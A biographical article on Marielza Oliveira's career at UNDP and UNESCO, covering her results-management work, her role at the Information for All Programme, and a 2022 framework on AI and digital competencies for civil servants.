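# Marielza Oliveira: career from UNDP to UNESCO's Communication and Information Sector

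## Education and career before UNESCO, up to 2015

Marielza Oliveira is a Brazilian former United Nations official who came to the organisation from engineering research and business education. She worked for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) from 2001 to 2015. She then directed the Beijing office of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) until 2020, and later held two director posts in Paris, where her work included artificial intelligence policy. She has since left UNESCO. She chairs the advisory committee of UNU-EGOV, the United Nations University's institute for electronic governance, according to the university's *Marielza Oliveira*.

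Oliveira's two main employers, UNDP and UNESCO, both belong to the UN system. UNDP runs development projects inside countries, mostly together with the government. It describes itself in its *Portfólio dos Projetos do PNUD Brasil à Luz dos Objetivos de Desenvolvimento* (2016) as the UN's largest programme, with a presence in more than 170 countries. UNESCO is a specialised agency for education, science, culture and communication, and much of its work is getting member states to agree on common standards and then advising them on how to meet them.

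The public record of Oliveira's career consists mostly of short biographies that universities and conference organisers published when she came to speak. She or her office presumably supplied much of the wording. *Marielza Oliveira*, from the electronic governance conference series ICEGOV, gives the fullest account of her duties but almost no dates. The dates come mainly from Peking University's *[Lecture] UNESCO and Its Role on Digital Transformation and Emerging Technologies* (2022) and, for the UNDP period, from Tsinghua University's *Marielza OLIVERIA* (2020), a forum guest page that misspells her surname.

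| Years | Post | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1991 or 1989–1997 | Systems engineer | US Army Construction Engineering Research Laboratory, Illinois |
| 1995–1999 | Senior consultant | Fundação Dom Cabral, Brazil |
| 2000–2001 | Director of Executive Education | Ibmec Business School, Brazil |
| June 2001–2006 | Programme officer; campaign manager for the Millennium Development Goals | UNDP, Brazil office |
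| June 2006–2009 | Senior project adviser | UNDP, Latin America and Caribbean bureau |
| From November 2009 | Adviser | UNDP, Executive Office of the Administrator |
| October 2014–2015 | Head of performance monitoring and analysis | UNDP |
| No date | Associate Director for Governance | UNITAR, the UN's training institute |
| 2015–2020 | Director | UNESCO, Beijing |
| From February 2021 | Director for Partnerships and Operational Programme Monitoring | UNESCO, Paris |
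| 2020s | Director, Division for Digital Inclusion, Policies and Transformation | UNESCO, Paris |

### Degrees

Tsinghua University lists Oliveira's first degree as economics but does not say where or when she earned it. She then earned a Master of Science in finance (1990) and a PhD in business administration (1995) at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. According to ICEGOV, her doctorate included a minor in cognitive science.

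The university's repository holds a 1995 dissertation by Marielza O.B. Martins, who is very probably Oliveira. *An experimental investigation of the effects of perceived price fairness* (Martins, 1995) examines how buyers judge whether a price is fair. The unusual first name, the university, the department and the year all match, but neither ICEGOV nor Peking University mentions the thesis or the surname Martins.

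The thesis examines how buyers react when they learn that the same seller charged someone else a different price for the same product. Buyers judged the fairness of the price by both what the other person had paid and what that person could afford, so a neighbour's discount looks different if the neighbour is poor. Perceived fairness affected how much of a sacrifice the payment felt like, and the effects of that sacrifice differed between basic necessities and luxuries.

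### The Army laboratory

Oliveira also worked as a systems engineer at the US Army Construction Engineering Research Laboratory in Champaign, Illinois. According to Peking University, she was in charge of developing AI systems at the laboratory. ICEGOV says she built award-winning decision support and expert systems for the Department of Defense. It is unclear which awards these systems won, as the only honour from the laboratory on ICEGOV's list is a letter of commendation for her nomination as its researcher of the year.

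An expert system is a computer program that applies a human specialist's rules to one narrow problem. Expert systems were a leading form of applied AI in the 1980s. An ordinary program follows a fixed series of steps, but many office decisions have no such series. An engineer ranking next year's repair jobs, for example, uses rules of thumb. To build an expert system, developers interview the engineer and write those rules in if-then form. A rule might be that if a roof leaks and the building houses troops, the repair moves to high priority. The program then combines the rules that fit a case to reach a recommendation.

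Publications from the laboratory show what the technology looked like in that setting, though Oliveira is not an author of any described here. For *Survey of the State-of-the-Art Expert/Knowledge Based Systems in Civil Engineering* (1986), Kim, Maher and colleagues sent about 280 questionnaires to universities and companies and got about half of them back. Thirty-three replies reported active work on expert systems. Published articles were scarce, which suggested, according to the survey's introduction, that development was still at a very early stage. Commercial products existed only in structural and construction engineering.

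Four years later, *Employing Expert System Technologies to Real Property Management Decisionmaking* (Kappes, Kim and colleagues, 1990) explained why the Army wanted such programs. The Army owned real property worth $175 billion, including 1.1 billion square feet of buildings, and the people who knew how to look after it kept retiring or moving to other duties. Their replacements had to learn the job while working through many regulations from Congress, the Defense Department and the Army. An expert system could keep some of their predecessors' knowledge on a diskette.

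Kappes and colleagues set conditions for where this would work. Real experts had to exist, agree on the right answers (otherwise nobody could check the program's), and be able to explain how they reached them. The task had to be well understood and small enough to break into simple parts.

The main case was ranking repair projects. Each year a base's engineering office asked its customers, such as brigade and battalion commanders, for their top ten projects in each of two budget accounts. Inspectors generally checked anything above $50,000. A senior manager then read every work order, sorted the projects into high, medium and low priority, and ranked each group to produce one list for the base commander to approve. The team produced only a conceptual outline of a system to automate this judgement. They did build a prototype for a second task, scheduling design work, with a rule for estimating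 how long a project's design would take.

In *Automated knowledge acquistion for building diagnosis expert systems*, Gatton and Kearney describe getting rules from experts as the bottleneck in building expert systems. They developed a tool at the laboratory that already contained general knowledge about diagnosing faults in physical systems. The tool represented a particular building or machine as a hierarchy of subassemblies and components, and used this to help produce a diagnostic expert system.

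Oliveira's dates at the laboratory are uncertain. Peking University's biography gives 1989–1997. *Oliveira, Marielza* (2023), published by Orbicom, a network of UNESCO chairs in communication, gives 1987–1991 but otherwise matches the Peking text almost word for word. The shorter period seems more likely, because the Peking text has several typing errors and its dates would have her working for the Army in Illinois for two years after she became a consultant in Brazil. That overlap is possible, since either job could have been part-time. An Army personnel record or a laboratory report with her name on it would settle the dates.

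### Business schools in Brazil

From 1995 to 1999 Oliveira was a senior consultant at Fundação Dom Cabral, a Brazilian business school, where she advised global corporations on marketing and financial strategy. The dissertation, if it is hers, is on a related subject, how customers respond to prices. In 2000 she moved to Ibmec Business School as Director of Executive Education. According to ICEGOV, she oversaw 12 executive MBA programmes there, with more than 800 students.

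ICEGOV also lists two honours without dates, the J.M. Jones Award in Business Administration and a place among Brazil's 15 most important specialists in corporate governance in a guide from the business magazine *Exame*.

### UNDP in Brazil, 2001–2006

Oliveira joined UNDP's Brazil office in June 2001. Tsinghua University describes her as a project leader "of Brazilian government". ICEGOV calls her a programme officer for democratic governance who oversaw the fiscal modernisation of seven state finance secretariats (which collect state taxes and manage state accounts), the capital markets regulator and other bodies.

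These departments mattered to national policy because the federal government needed all levels of government to balance their books after the Plano Real, Brazil's 1994 currency reform, brought very high inflation under control. According to UNDP's *Avaliação dos Resultados de Desenvolvimento* (2011), the Portuguese text of an independent evaluation, this fiscal adjustment was central to the federal plan for 2000–2003, and programmes to modernise tax administration helped revenue grow.

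UNDP's contribution was largely practical. The federal government was short of qualified people and hired them through UNDP and other UN agencies. These recruits ran priority social programmes from inside the ministries. After labour prosecutors intervened, the government turned to competitive examinations and opened 213,015 permanent posts between 2001 and 2010.

The evaluators viewed the results in this field favourably. In a brief on their findings, UNDP reports extensive effects on tax collection and lists the state finance secretariats among the bodies that by then had an established professional staff. UNDP spent $1.34 billion in Brazil from 2002 to 2010, close to $400 million of it on modernisation of the state.

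It is harder to say how much of the improvement was due to UNDP, and harder still to say how much was due to one programme officer. In the English text of UNDP's *Assessment of Development Results* (2011), project participants report that the organisation contributed little substantive knowledge except in public security and the environment. Money may partly explain this. UNDP earned commissions for managing projects, so it took on a great many of them, and its specialists' knowledge played a minor role. The evaluators also judged that the benefits would last only to a limited extent. Government demand for UNDP's traditional projects fell after a new administration took office in 2003, midway through Oliveira's time in the UNDP office.

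She also managed UNDP's campaign in Brazil for the Millennium Development Goals, eight goals on poverty, health, education and related matters that the UN wanted countries to reach by 2015. ICEGOV does not name the campaign, but it was presumably connected with "Nós Podemos – 8 Jeitos de Mudar o Mundo" ("We Can: 8 Ways to Change the World"), which began in 2004. According to Fiep, the industry federation of the state of Paraná, that campaign grew out of the National Movement for Citizenship and Solidarity, which the federal government, UNDP, businesses and social organisations founded the same year. The campaign designed eight icons, one for each goal, which other countries and the UN's headquarters adopted.

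The movement also had tools for tracking the numbers, including a web portal, an observatory of social indicators and the DevInfo database system, according to *Participação Social como Ferramenta para o Alcance das Metas do Milênio* (Oliveira, 2012), a monograph by Wagner Oliveira, not Marielza.

### The awards of 2005 and 2007

According to ICEGOV, Oliveira received a 2005 UNDP Administrator's Award for Innovation and Commitment and a special recognition in UNDP's 2007 Human Development Awards for innovation in a "Human Development Measurement Tool". ICEGOV does not say what the 2005 award was for.

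There is independent evidence for the 2007 award. UNDP gave the Human Development Awards every two years to the best national and regional reports on poverty and inequality. Scoop's *UN pays tribute to China Report among the winners* (2007) reproduces the announcement, which lists a special recognition for Brazil for innovation in measuring progress towards the Millennium Development Goals. Afghanistan, Liberia and Guatemala also received special recognition, on other grounds. Kongehuset's *Human Development Awards* (2007), a notice from the Norwegian royal household, lists the five main prizes by category. Costa Rica won the prize for concepts or measurement. Crown Prince Haakon sat on the jury, which chose from more than 50 entries from 39 countries.

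Brazil did receive the award, for roughly the reason Oliveira's biography gives. UNDP's announcement named countries but not the people behind their work, so the biography is the only source for her part in it. Her involvement is believable because she had run the Brazil office's campaign for the same goals until the year before.

### Regional bureau and headquarters, 2006–2015

In June 2006 Oliveira moved to UNDP's Bureau for Latin America and the Caribbean, which supervises the country offices in that region. Tsinghua University gives her title as senior project adviser, while Peking University describes her as a country manager for a portfolio of Latin American countries. According to ICEGOV, she oversaw and supported several UNDP offices and programmes. These descriptions are compatible, but none of them includes the names of the countries.

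The undated UNITAR post may belong around the end of this period. ICEGOV lists it between her work at UNDP's headquarters and her work on Latin America, in what seems to be reverse chronological order, which would place it in or near 2009. According to Tsinghua University, she left the bureau in 2009 and joined the Executive Office that November, so there could have been a gap of some months. She could also have gone to UNITAR on loan later. Peking University lists her at UNDP continuously from 2001 to 2015 and omits UNITAR.

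In November 2009 she became an adviser on results management in the Executive Office, which serves UNDP's head, the Administrator. Results management means setting measurable targets for programmes, collecting data on them and using the data in decisions and reports.

At UNDP this started in each country. The local office and the government agreed on a country programme document with the results they wanted over several years. Each result needed an indicator, meaning a figure that could be collected regularly, with a starting value and a target. Once a year the office compared the latest figures with the targets in a results-oriented annual report. Headquarters used the reports from all the offices for its own analysis and to report to UNDP's governing board. In a later, undated presentation, UNDP's Brazil office lists the related routine for projects, including annual work plans, field visits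 and a yearly meeting of the three parties to a project.

The worldwide target was to cut extreme poverty to half its 1990 level, and Brazil set itself a harder target of a quarter. Ecopolítica's *Objetivos de Desenvolvimento do Milênio*, a summary of the national progress report for 2014, records that the country had met the worldwide target by 2012.

A figure like that shows whether poverty fell, but not whether a particular programme was responsible. Establishing that requires a comparison, such as the one UNDP describes in the Portuguese text of the Brazil evaluation. Bolsa Família, a federal programme that UNDP helped to monitor, paid cash to poor families on condition that they kept their children in school and had them vaccinated. The social development ministry compared families in the programme with a control group. Families who received the money had higher school enrolment, more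 frequent vaccination and more prenatal visits, and their children gained more weight.

UNDP's own programmes often fell short of this standard. The 2011 evaluation found that most programme documents for Brazil lacked objective goals and that the country office had difficulty supplying organised figures. It relied partly on interviews to fill the gaps. Without clear targets, annual reports had little to measure. The evaluation covers 2002 to 2010, which includes most of Oliveira's years in the Brazil office and the beginning of her time at headquarters, where the quality of such data was part of her job.

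In October 2014 she became head of UNDP's performance monitoring and analysis team. According to Tsinghua University, her duties were performance analysis, reporting and support for strategic decisions. Peking University describes her headquarters role as global results manager, with "data scientist" in brackets. Neither university names a report or system her team produced. She led the team for little more than a year at most, because she left UNDP in 2015 to run UNESCO's office in Beijing.

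## Director posts at UNESCO, 2015 onwards: Beijing and Paris

Oliveira moved from UNDP to UNESCO in 2015 to run its Beijing office. None of her biographies gives the month she started, but UNESCO was recruiting for the post by 9 March that year, when India's Ministry of Education listed the vacancy on its website as *UNESCO post of Director (D-1) Level in Beijing* (2015). D-1 is the lower of the two director grades in the UN system.

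### Beijing, 2015–2020

The office dates from 1984. As director, Oliveira managed its staff and projects and represented UNESCO to the governments of China, North Korea, South Korea, Japan and Mongolia. These countries have about a fifth of the world's population and produce around a quarter of its economic output, according to UNESCO's *Annual Report 2024* for the office.

The office works in all of UNESCO's fields: education, natural sciences, social and human sciences, culture, and communication and information. Oliveira later specialised in communication and information. UNESCO's *CI Who's Who?*, a staff list from March 2020, includes only one person in Beijing for that field, a national professional officer (a locally recruited specialist).

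By 2020 China paid more into UNESCO's regular budget than any other country, about $40.6 million, according to Global Times' *China's support and contribution to UNESCO* (2020). Global Times is a Chinese state-owned newspaper, but it took the figures from documents that UNESCO's press office had sent it. China's support also included about 30 partnerships, together worth about $32 million, with organizations such as local governments and companies. It is unclear how many of these the Beijing office handled.

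In May 2019 Oliveira attended the opening of the Conference on Dialogue of Asian Civilizations in Beijing, where President Xi Jinping gave the main speech. She then gave an interview to CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster. "The kind of waste of resources we see in protectionism is terrible," she said in Ai's *UNESCO official* (2019), and added that countries could use those resources for development and cooperation. She named extremism, the environment and climate among the problems that need a joint effort. Xi's call for cultures to understand and learn from each other had impressed her, as had his 2014 visit to UNESCO's headquarters.

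The interview is weak evidence of her own opinions. UNESCO's representative in Beijing could hardly criticise the host country's president at his own conference, and CGTN made it for a series that accompanied the event. Much of what she said about dialogue and cooperation is also standard UNESCO language.

UNESCO held its International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Education in Beijing the same week, from 16 to 18 May. Fifty ministers and deputy ministers attended, along with around 500 other international representatives. The main result was the Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence and Education. Participants agreed that education systems should keep investing in human intelligence and treat AI as a tool to extend it. The conference report also calls for a common AI competency framework, a structured list of the knowledge and skills that teachers and learners need. Later,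 while Oliveira was in Paris, UNESCO published one for civil servants.

Oliveira seems to have played a small part in the conference. UNESCO (2019) credits two Education Sector officials in Paris, Borhene Chakroun and Fengchun Miao, with coordinating the event, and Miao with working out its structure and topics. China's education ministry co-organised it with the country's National Commission for UNESCO, which links the government with the organisation. UNESCO thanks the Beijing office for "facilitating its delivery", which probably means practical help with the arrangements. As head of the office, Oliveira was presumably responsible for that help, but her name does not appear in the acknowledgements.

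The pandemic dominated her last year in Beijing. On 20 May 2020 the office held an online dialogue in which 120 people from 68 countries presented what they were doing about the pandemic. They had all taken part in earlier youth forums on the heritage of the Silk Roads, the old trade routes across Asia. The Chinese National Commission and the city governments of Nanjing and Changsha co-organised the dialogue. UNESCO also led a UN campaign against racism linked to COVID-19, which received almost 9 million views on the Chinese social network Weibo. Global Times reports on both activities without mentioning Oliveira.

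She was still director on 29 November 2020, according to Tsinghua University's guest page of that date. Her successor, Shahbaz Khan, made his first official visit as director on 26 May 2021, according to *UNESCO Beijing Office director visited SUSTech and ICHEI* (2021), a notice from UNESCO-ICHEI, the higher education centre that received him. By then Oliveira had been in her next post for about three months.

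### The CI Sector in 2020

That post was in UNESCO's Communication and Information Sector (CI Sector) in Paris, which covers press freedom, access to information, digital policy and documentary heritage. The sector was small for that range of subjects. In March 2020, eleven months before Oliveira joined, it had about eighty staff across headquarters and field offices, and Moez Chakchouk led it as Assistant Director-General.

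Four sections did most of the work on particular subjects:

- Freedom of Expression and Safety of Journalists monitored press freedom and ran campaigns such as World Press Freedom Day. Its chief was Guilherme Canela.
- Universal Access to Information helped countries to apply their laws on access to information. It also worked on access for people with disabilities and indigenous peoples.
- Media and Information Literacy and Media Development dealt with journalism education, community media and the public's ability to judge what it reads and hears.
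- Digital Innovation and Transformation coordinated work on AI and other new technologies across UNESCO.

A separate unit for documentary heritage managed Memory of the World, UNESCO's programme for identifying and preserving important documents, and worked on preserving software source code.

The sector also had two "functional directors", whose responsibilities cut across the sections. Guy Berger was Director for Strategy and Policy. Chakchouk, who ran the whole sector, was also acting Director for Partnerships and Operational Programme Monitoring.

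The director for partnerships and monitoring was also secretary of the Information for All Programme (IFAP), an intergovernmental programme on access to information. The post seems to have come with almost no staff. Besides Chakchouk, UNESCO's staff list has only one person under that heading, Ricardo de Guimaraes Pinto, a programme specialist for IFAP.

### Two posts in Paris

Oliveira became Director for Partnerships and Operational Programme Monitoring in February 2021. Peking University and Orbicom both give this date, but their biographies are nearly identical and should count as one source. The date fits with her still being in Beijing at the end of November.

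UNESCO's staff list does not describe the post's duties. Partnerships presumably meant finding governments, companies and other organisations to fund the sector's projects or take part in them. Operational programme monitoring presumably meant checking whether projects were on schedule and getting results, which would have been close to Oliveira's results management work at UNDP. The limits of her responsibilities are unclear because the sector's Executive Office was also in charge of monitoring, evaluation and coordinating fundraising.

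By early 2023 Oliveira was director of the Division for Digital Inclusion and Policies and Digital Transformation (the digital division). The sector had regrouped its work by then. A UNESCO brochure (2023) lists six fields. Three match the work of the digital division: access to information and digital inclusion, digital policies and transformation, and documentary heritage. The other three, freedom of expression, media development, and media and information literacy, make up the name of the sector's other division.

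In 2024, UNESCO published a vacancy notice for a new director of the digital division. The post was again at grade D-1, with a two-year renewable contract. According to the notice, the director reported to the Assistant Director-General and supervised two section chiefs and one unit head.

| | Partnerships and monitoring post | Digital division |
|---|---|---|
| Oliveira's dates | From February 2021 | By January 2023 to 2024 |
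| Kind of post | Functional director | Line manager |
| Staff | One IFAP specialist on the March 2020 list | Two sections and one unit |
| Main responsibilities | Partnerships and programme monitoring across the sector | Access to information, multilingualism, digital policy, documentary heritage |
| Secretary of IFAP | Yes | Yes |

The division's sections match two of the fields in the brochure. In 2025 GFMD, a network of media development organisations, carried an advertisement for the chief of the section on universal access to information and digital inclusion. *Prateek Sibal*, an IGF speaker profile, names the Digital Policies and Digital Transformation Section, where Sibal leads the CI Sector's work on AI, with a focus on training for governments, parliaments and courts. The unit is presumably the one for documentary heritage, since the director ran the Memory of the World secretariat.

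The director's responsibilities, according to the vacancy notice, included:

- helping member states develop policies and skills for digital transformation and AI, including for closing gaps between women and men
- programmes on access to information and on open and free solutions
- work on multilingualism, including indigenous languages, and follow-up to a 2003 UNESCO recommendation on languages and access to cyberspace
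- Memory of the World and follow-up to a 2015 recommendation on preserving documents, including digital ones.

UNESCO recommendations do not bind member states as a treaty would, so follow-up mostly means advising governments and tracking what they do.

According to the notice, the director was also responsible for the division's partnership strategy and for finding donors among governments, companies, foundations and wealthy individuals. UNESCO's regular budget comes from its members' dues, but many projects depend on voluntary funds. The new post therefore still included partnership work, now for one division. It also brought control over a budget and staff, which the partnerships and monitoring post seems largely to have lacked.

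According to ICEGOV, Oliveira supported member states on access to information, digital inclusion, digital transformation and the protection of documentary heritage. UNESCO's notice for her successor is consistent with this account, though it may not match her duties in every detail.

Oliveira's title probably changed between May 2022 and January 2023. Peking University used the old title when it announced a lecture by her on 17 May 2022. The earliest dated use of the new one seems to be in *Marielza Oliveira, UNESCO* (2023), an interview page of 14 January 2023 from the Institute for Accountability in the Digital Age (I4ADA), where it appears incorrectly as "division for digital inclusion, policies and information". The change could have come earlier, because hosts often reuse old biographies. It is unclear whether UNESCO appointed her to a new post or changed the title and duties of the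 one she already had.

### Secretary of the Information for All Programme

Oliveira remained responsible for IFAP in the digital division, and ICEGOV lists the programme's secretariat in her full title. UNESCO set up the programme in 2001 so that governments could discuss and cooperate on access to information. Its six priorities are information for development, accessibility, literacy, ethics, preservation and multilingualism. Working groups of outside experts deal with particular priorities, and some countries have national committees.

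IFAP's Intergovernmental Council of 22 member states, rather than its secretary, decides the programme's policy. A six-member bureau leads the council. The council elected the bureau for 2020–2021 at a meeting in Paris on 2 March 2020, according to India Education Diary's *Pledging support to those most in need*.

The secretary is the UNESCO official who keeps the programme running between and during these meetings. The 2024 vacancy notice lists three tasks: organising the meetings of the council and bureau and keeping information moving between their members; coordinating the work of carrying out their decisions; and seeking contacts and joint projects with member states, other UNESCO bodies, civil society and companies.

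IFAP developed its current strategic plan partly under Oliveira. The council began shaping it at an online session from 22 to 25 September 2020, according to IFACCA's *UNESCO IFAP set to deliberate on challenges in building inclusive knowledge societies* (2020). She was still in Beijing then, but the plan covers 2023 to 2029, so much of the drafting and negotiation presumably took place after she moved to Paris. It is unclear how much of the text is hers, since a secretary prepares documents for governments to change and approve.

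Xianhong Hu joined the IFAP secretariat in 2021, the same year as Oliveira, according to the International Telecommunication Union's conference page *Harnessing digital public goods and fostering digital cooperation* (2025). She had led UNESCO's project on indicators for internet development since 2013.

### Seats on internet governance bodies

Internet governance means the rules and technical arrangements that keep the internet working, and the institutions that agree on them. No single body is in charge, so an organisation with an interest in the subject has to follow many of them. ICEGOV lists these roles for Oliveira:

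- Observer in the Multistakeholder Advisory Group of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss internet policy. The group puts together the programme of the meeting, and the UN Secretary-General appoints its members, as IGF (2025) explains in a summary report.
- Observer in three of the forum's policy networks, which work on their subjects between the yearly meetings. The subjects are AI, internet fragmentation (the risk that the global internet will split into separate parts) and meaningful access (connections good and cheap enough to be useful).
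- Observer in ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses.
- Observer in the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, which deals with conflicts between national laws online.
- Observer in the European Commission's High-Level Group on Internet Governance.
- UNESCO's representative on the membership committee of the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, a joint body of ITU and UNESCO that promotes internet access.

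An observer can follow a body's work and often speak, but does not have a member's say in its decisions. Most of these seats therefore let UNESCO stay informed and put its views forward. ICEGOV gives no dates for them, and Oliveira may not have held them all at once.

On 15 February 2024, Oliveira was on the panel of a briefing about a forthcoming conference on the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in two parts in 2003 and 2005. UNESCO co-organised the conference with ITU, UNDP and the UN's trade and development body, according to ITU's *Final Brief on the WSIS+20 Forum High-Level Event* (2024).

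On 27 February 2024 she spoke for UNESCO at a consultation on that year's Internet Governance Forum. In her short statement, in *First IGF 2024 Open Consultations* (2024), she listed updates on UNESCO's work on guidelines for online platforms, the internet indicators, training for public officials and the future of the summit process, and invited participants to take part in two reviews.

### Succession and UNU-EGOV

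The statement of 27 February is also the last dated evidence of Oliveira in the post. UNESCO advertised for a new director that spring, with a deadline of 15 May 2024, in a notice that called the post "this vacant position". This suggests she had left or was about to leave, but it does not prove that she had left by May, because UN bodies often advertise a post before its holder goes.

Guilherme Canela became director of the digital division and secretary of IFAP in January 2025, according to ITU. None of the published biographies gives Oliveira's exact leaving date or a reason for leaving. She must have left between the end of February 2024 and January 2025, probably in the first half of that period. It is unclear who ran the division if there was a gap before Canela took over.

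Canela had headed the sector's freedom of expression section earlier, in 2020. He still held both roles in May 2026, when IFAP briefed more than 80 delegates in its 25th anniversary year. By then, the council had endorsed a manual of operations, partly to revive the national committees, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO IFAP focuses on digital inclusion* (2026). UNESCO was also encouraging countries without a committee to set one up. In January 2026, UNESCO named Mariya Gabriel, a former foreign minister of Bulgaria, as Assistant Director-General and new head of the CI Sector, according to CGTN (2026).

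Oliveira now chairs the advisory committee of UNU-EGOV, a United Nations University institute in Portugal. The university also calls her an external member, which presumably means she is not on its staff. An ICEGOV page listing her as a panellist gives the committee as her affiliation. Neither that page nor the university's is dated, so it is unclear when she joined. The institute works on digital government, which is close to her work in Paris, and has contacts with UNESCO. In July 2025, IFAP named UNU-EGOV among the main participants in an Internet Governance Forum group on measuring digital inclusion, which Hu had started.

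## AI and digital programmes during her Paris years

UNESCO has no single department for AI. Each sector handles the part of the subject closest to its own field. Oliveira, in *Reinforcing AI and Digital Transformation Competencies for Improved Service Delivery*, an undated set of slides from her time at the digital division, divides the work like this:

- Culture: diversity of expression and inclusion
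- Education: AI for teaching and learning, and preparing for changes in work
- Science: disaster risk and climate change
- Social and human sciences: ethical norms
- Communication and information: human rights, access, journalism, digital transformation and competencies

UNESCO's best-known text on AI, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, therefore came from outside the CI Sector. Member states adopted it in November 2021 as a shared standard for keeping AI in line with human rights. Its eleven chapters of policy advice cover subjects such as data, gender and the environment. Gabriela Ramos, whose department was responsible for it, described the text in a video for IGF's *Generative AI systems facing UNESCO AI Ethics Recommendation* (2023). She later wrote that she had led UNESCO's work on the recommendation and that Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African professor,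 had led the drafting, in an article promoting her own candidacy for director-general, Mail & Guardian's *From code to cooperation* (2025).

Oliveira's documented role in the recommendation came after its adoption. She told the same IGF session that IFAP promoted the recommendation and supported research and exchanges of good practice on it.

### The competency framework for civil servants

The main AI publication with Oliveira's name in it is the Broadband Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation Competencies for Civil Servants* (2022). It came from the commission's working group on AI capacity building. Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's Director-General, and Pekka Lundmark, Nokia's chief executive, co-chaired the group, and its members included the heads of the World Health Organization, ITU and UNDP.

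Tommaso Balbo Di Vinadio, Colin van Noordt, Carlos Vargas Alvarez del Castillo and Renata Avila wrote the report. The credits list Oliveira as a contributor, along with six UNESCO colleagues, and as one of twelve project coordinators. They do not describe each coordinator's role, so it is unclear how much of the content she shaped.

The study examined which competencies officials need to run digital and AI projects well and to create good conditions for digital transformation in society. It compared existing frameworks, courses and syllabi from governments, international organisations and universities, and found eight recurring competencies, including digital leadership, open data and AI. It then used interviews, case studies and consultations to look for gaps. This is a reasonable way to find out what specialists agree on, but it doesn't show that officials with these skills run better projects.

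The result has 14 competencies in three domains.

| Domain | Competencies |
|---|---|
| Digital planning and design | Systems thinking; problem identification and solutions; strategic foresight; agile strategy |
| Data use and governance | Digital literacy; data-driven decision-making; open data and open government; privacy and security; legal, regulatory and ethical frameworks; AI fundamentals |
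| Digital management and execution | People-centricity; iteration; agile execution; digital leadership |

Systems thinking means seeing how problems are connected, so that people working on waste also consider packaging, shopping habits and government controls. Agile methods break a project into short rounds of work, and the team changes its plans after each round. People-centricity means designing services around what people need, including people who don't use digital services.

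The paper also lists five attitudes: trust, creativity, adaptability, curiosity and experimentation. Trust covers sharing data with colleagues and admitting mistakes. Experimentation means taking calculated risks and accepting that some projects will fail.

The evidence behind individual competencies is uneven. To justify agile strategy, for example, the paper cites claims that 71% of organisations have adopted agile planning and that 60% of those companies then increased their profits. Ministries don't make profits, and the companies' profits might have risen without agile planning.

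### One competency at each level

Each competency has three proficiency levels: basic, intermediate and advanced. The framework recommends that every civil servant reach the basic level in all of them, whatever their job. At the intermediate level, officials can do harder tasks and guide others. At the advanced level, they can coach colleagues and spread the practice through their organisation. An additional "AI-specific" level covers what officials need to know when a project involves AI.

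AI fundamentals is the competency most directly about AI. Suppose a benefits office is thinking of using AI to sort applications:

1. **Basic.** Staff know what AI is and how it differs from other technology. They have a rough idea of what it could do for the office, and can tell systems that exist from futuristic ones.
2. **Intermediate.** Staff can work out where AI might fit into their own work and discuss the consequences, including environmental damage. Before starting, they ask what data the system needs, what effect it might have and whether it is worth the money.
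3. **Advanced.** Staff can review the system's design, understand the choices its developers made and recruit the right people for the project.
4. **AI-specific.** Staff know the latest technology well enough to develop, evaluate and maintain the system. They check it for algorithmic bias, such as wrongly rejecting one group of applicants more often than another, and set up ways to make it transparent and hold someone accountable for it.

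The levels are not entirely consistent. The advanced criteria mostly describe a manager, but the example given is a data scientist who uses machine learning. The AI-specific level also has different roles in different competencies. Under AI fundamentals it is in effect a fourth, specialist level, while under systems thinking it is closer to a separate topic, covering which data an AI service uses, where they come from and what their limits are.

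### Recommendations and limits

The report ends with nine recommendations. Five are for everyone involved:

- make people aware of the competencies that civil servants need
- help governments adapt the framework to their own needs
- make training materials openly available
- help governments monitor whether training improves results
- encourage cooperation between organisations that train civil servants.

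Two recommendations advise governments to start with a national digital strategy and follow it with a plan for building skills. They also advise governments to test the framework by including training in digital projects, while watching for vendor lock-in, where an office depends so heavily on one supplier that it cannot easily switch. The last two encourage universities to build courses on the framework and companies to contribute their expertise.

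The recommendation on monitoring is close to Oliveira's results management work at UNDP, though nothing shows that she proposed it.

The framework acknowledges that it does not diagnose the skills gaps of particular governments or examine wider conditions such as IT infrastructure. Its competencies overlap and are not matched to particular jobs, and it describes itself as a "menu of options". A government using it still has to find out what skills its staff lack and decide who needs which level, which is probably most of the work.

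The framework came out in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and its section on AI fundamentals does not mention generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content).

There seems to be no independent assessment of how governments have used the framework. In *Charting the future*, Avila Pinto analyses the framework and makes recommendations for a rights-based approach, but she is one of the report's four authors. It is therefore unclear how many governments have adopted it or whether it helped their officials handle AI better.

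### Presenting the framework to governments

Oliveira's slides are on the website of the UN's public administration network, so her audience was presumably government officials. She names three barriers to digital transformation:

- **Culture and organisation.** Institutions avoid experiments, and leaders give new ideas little support.
- **Data and infrastructure.** Governments invest too little in IT and manage their data poorly.
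- **Human resources.** Governments spend too little on digital and AI skills, and they buy technology without adapting it to their own organisation.

The framework mostly addresses the third barrier. Its five attitudes might help with the first, but an official who wants to experiment will achieve little if the minister punishes failure. Training does little to fix missing computers or unreliable records.

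The slides also partly fill the largest gap in the report. In them, Oliveira offered to assess governments' digital capacity against the framework, covering individuals and institutions. UNESCO would then design in-depth training based on the results. It also offered a collection of online learning materials. The contact was Prateek Sibal, from her division's digital policies section.

Her account of the consultations lists Asia, Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean, while the report's annex has summaries only for Africa and Latin America.

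The CI Sector also turned the report into a short policy brief, UNESCO's *AI and Digital Transformation Competencies for Civil Servants*, which Seet Ynn Tan drafted. Its examples of what digital government can achieve include Panama's paperless justice system, which cut processing times by 96%. That figure is from 2019, three years before the framework, so it supports digital government in general but does not show that the framework works.

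### Courses for officials, judges and legislators

The clearest follow-up came after Oliveira had left the post. On 10 November 2025, UNESCO and the University of Oxford's Saïd Business School launched "AI and Digital Transformation in Government", a free online course for civil servants. It takes 12 hours and leads to a joint certificate, according to Tränkner's *Equpping policymakers for the AI-Era* (2025). The modules cover human rights, ethics, data governance, inclusive service design and leadership, and students also practise with generative AI tools. The course opened in English and Spanish, with French, Portuguese and Arabic to follow.

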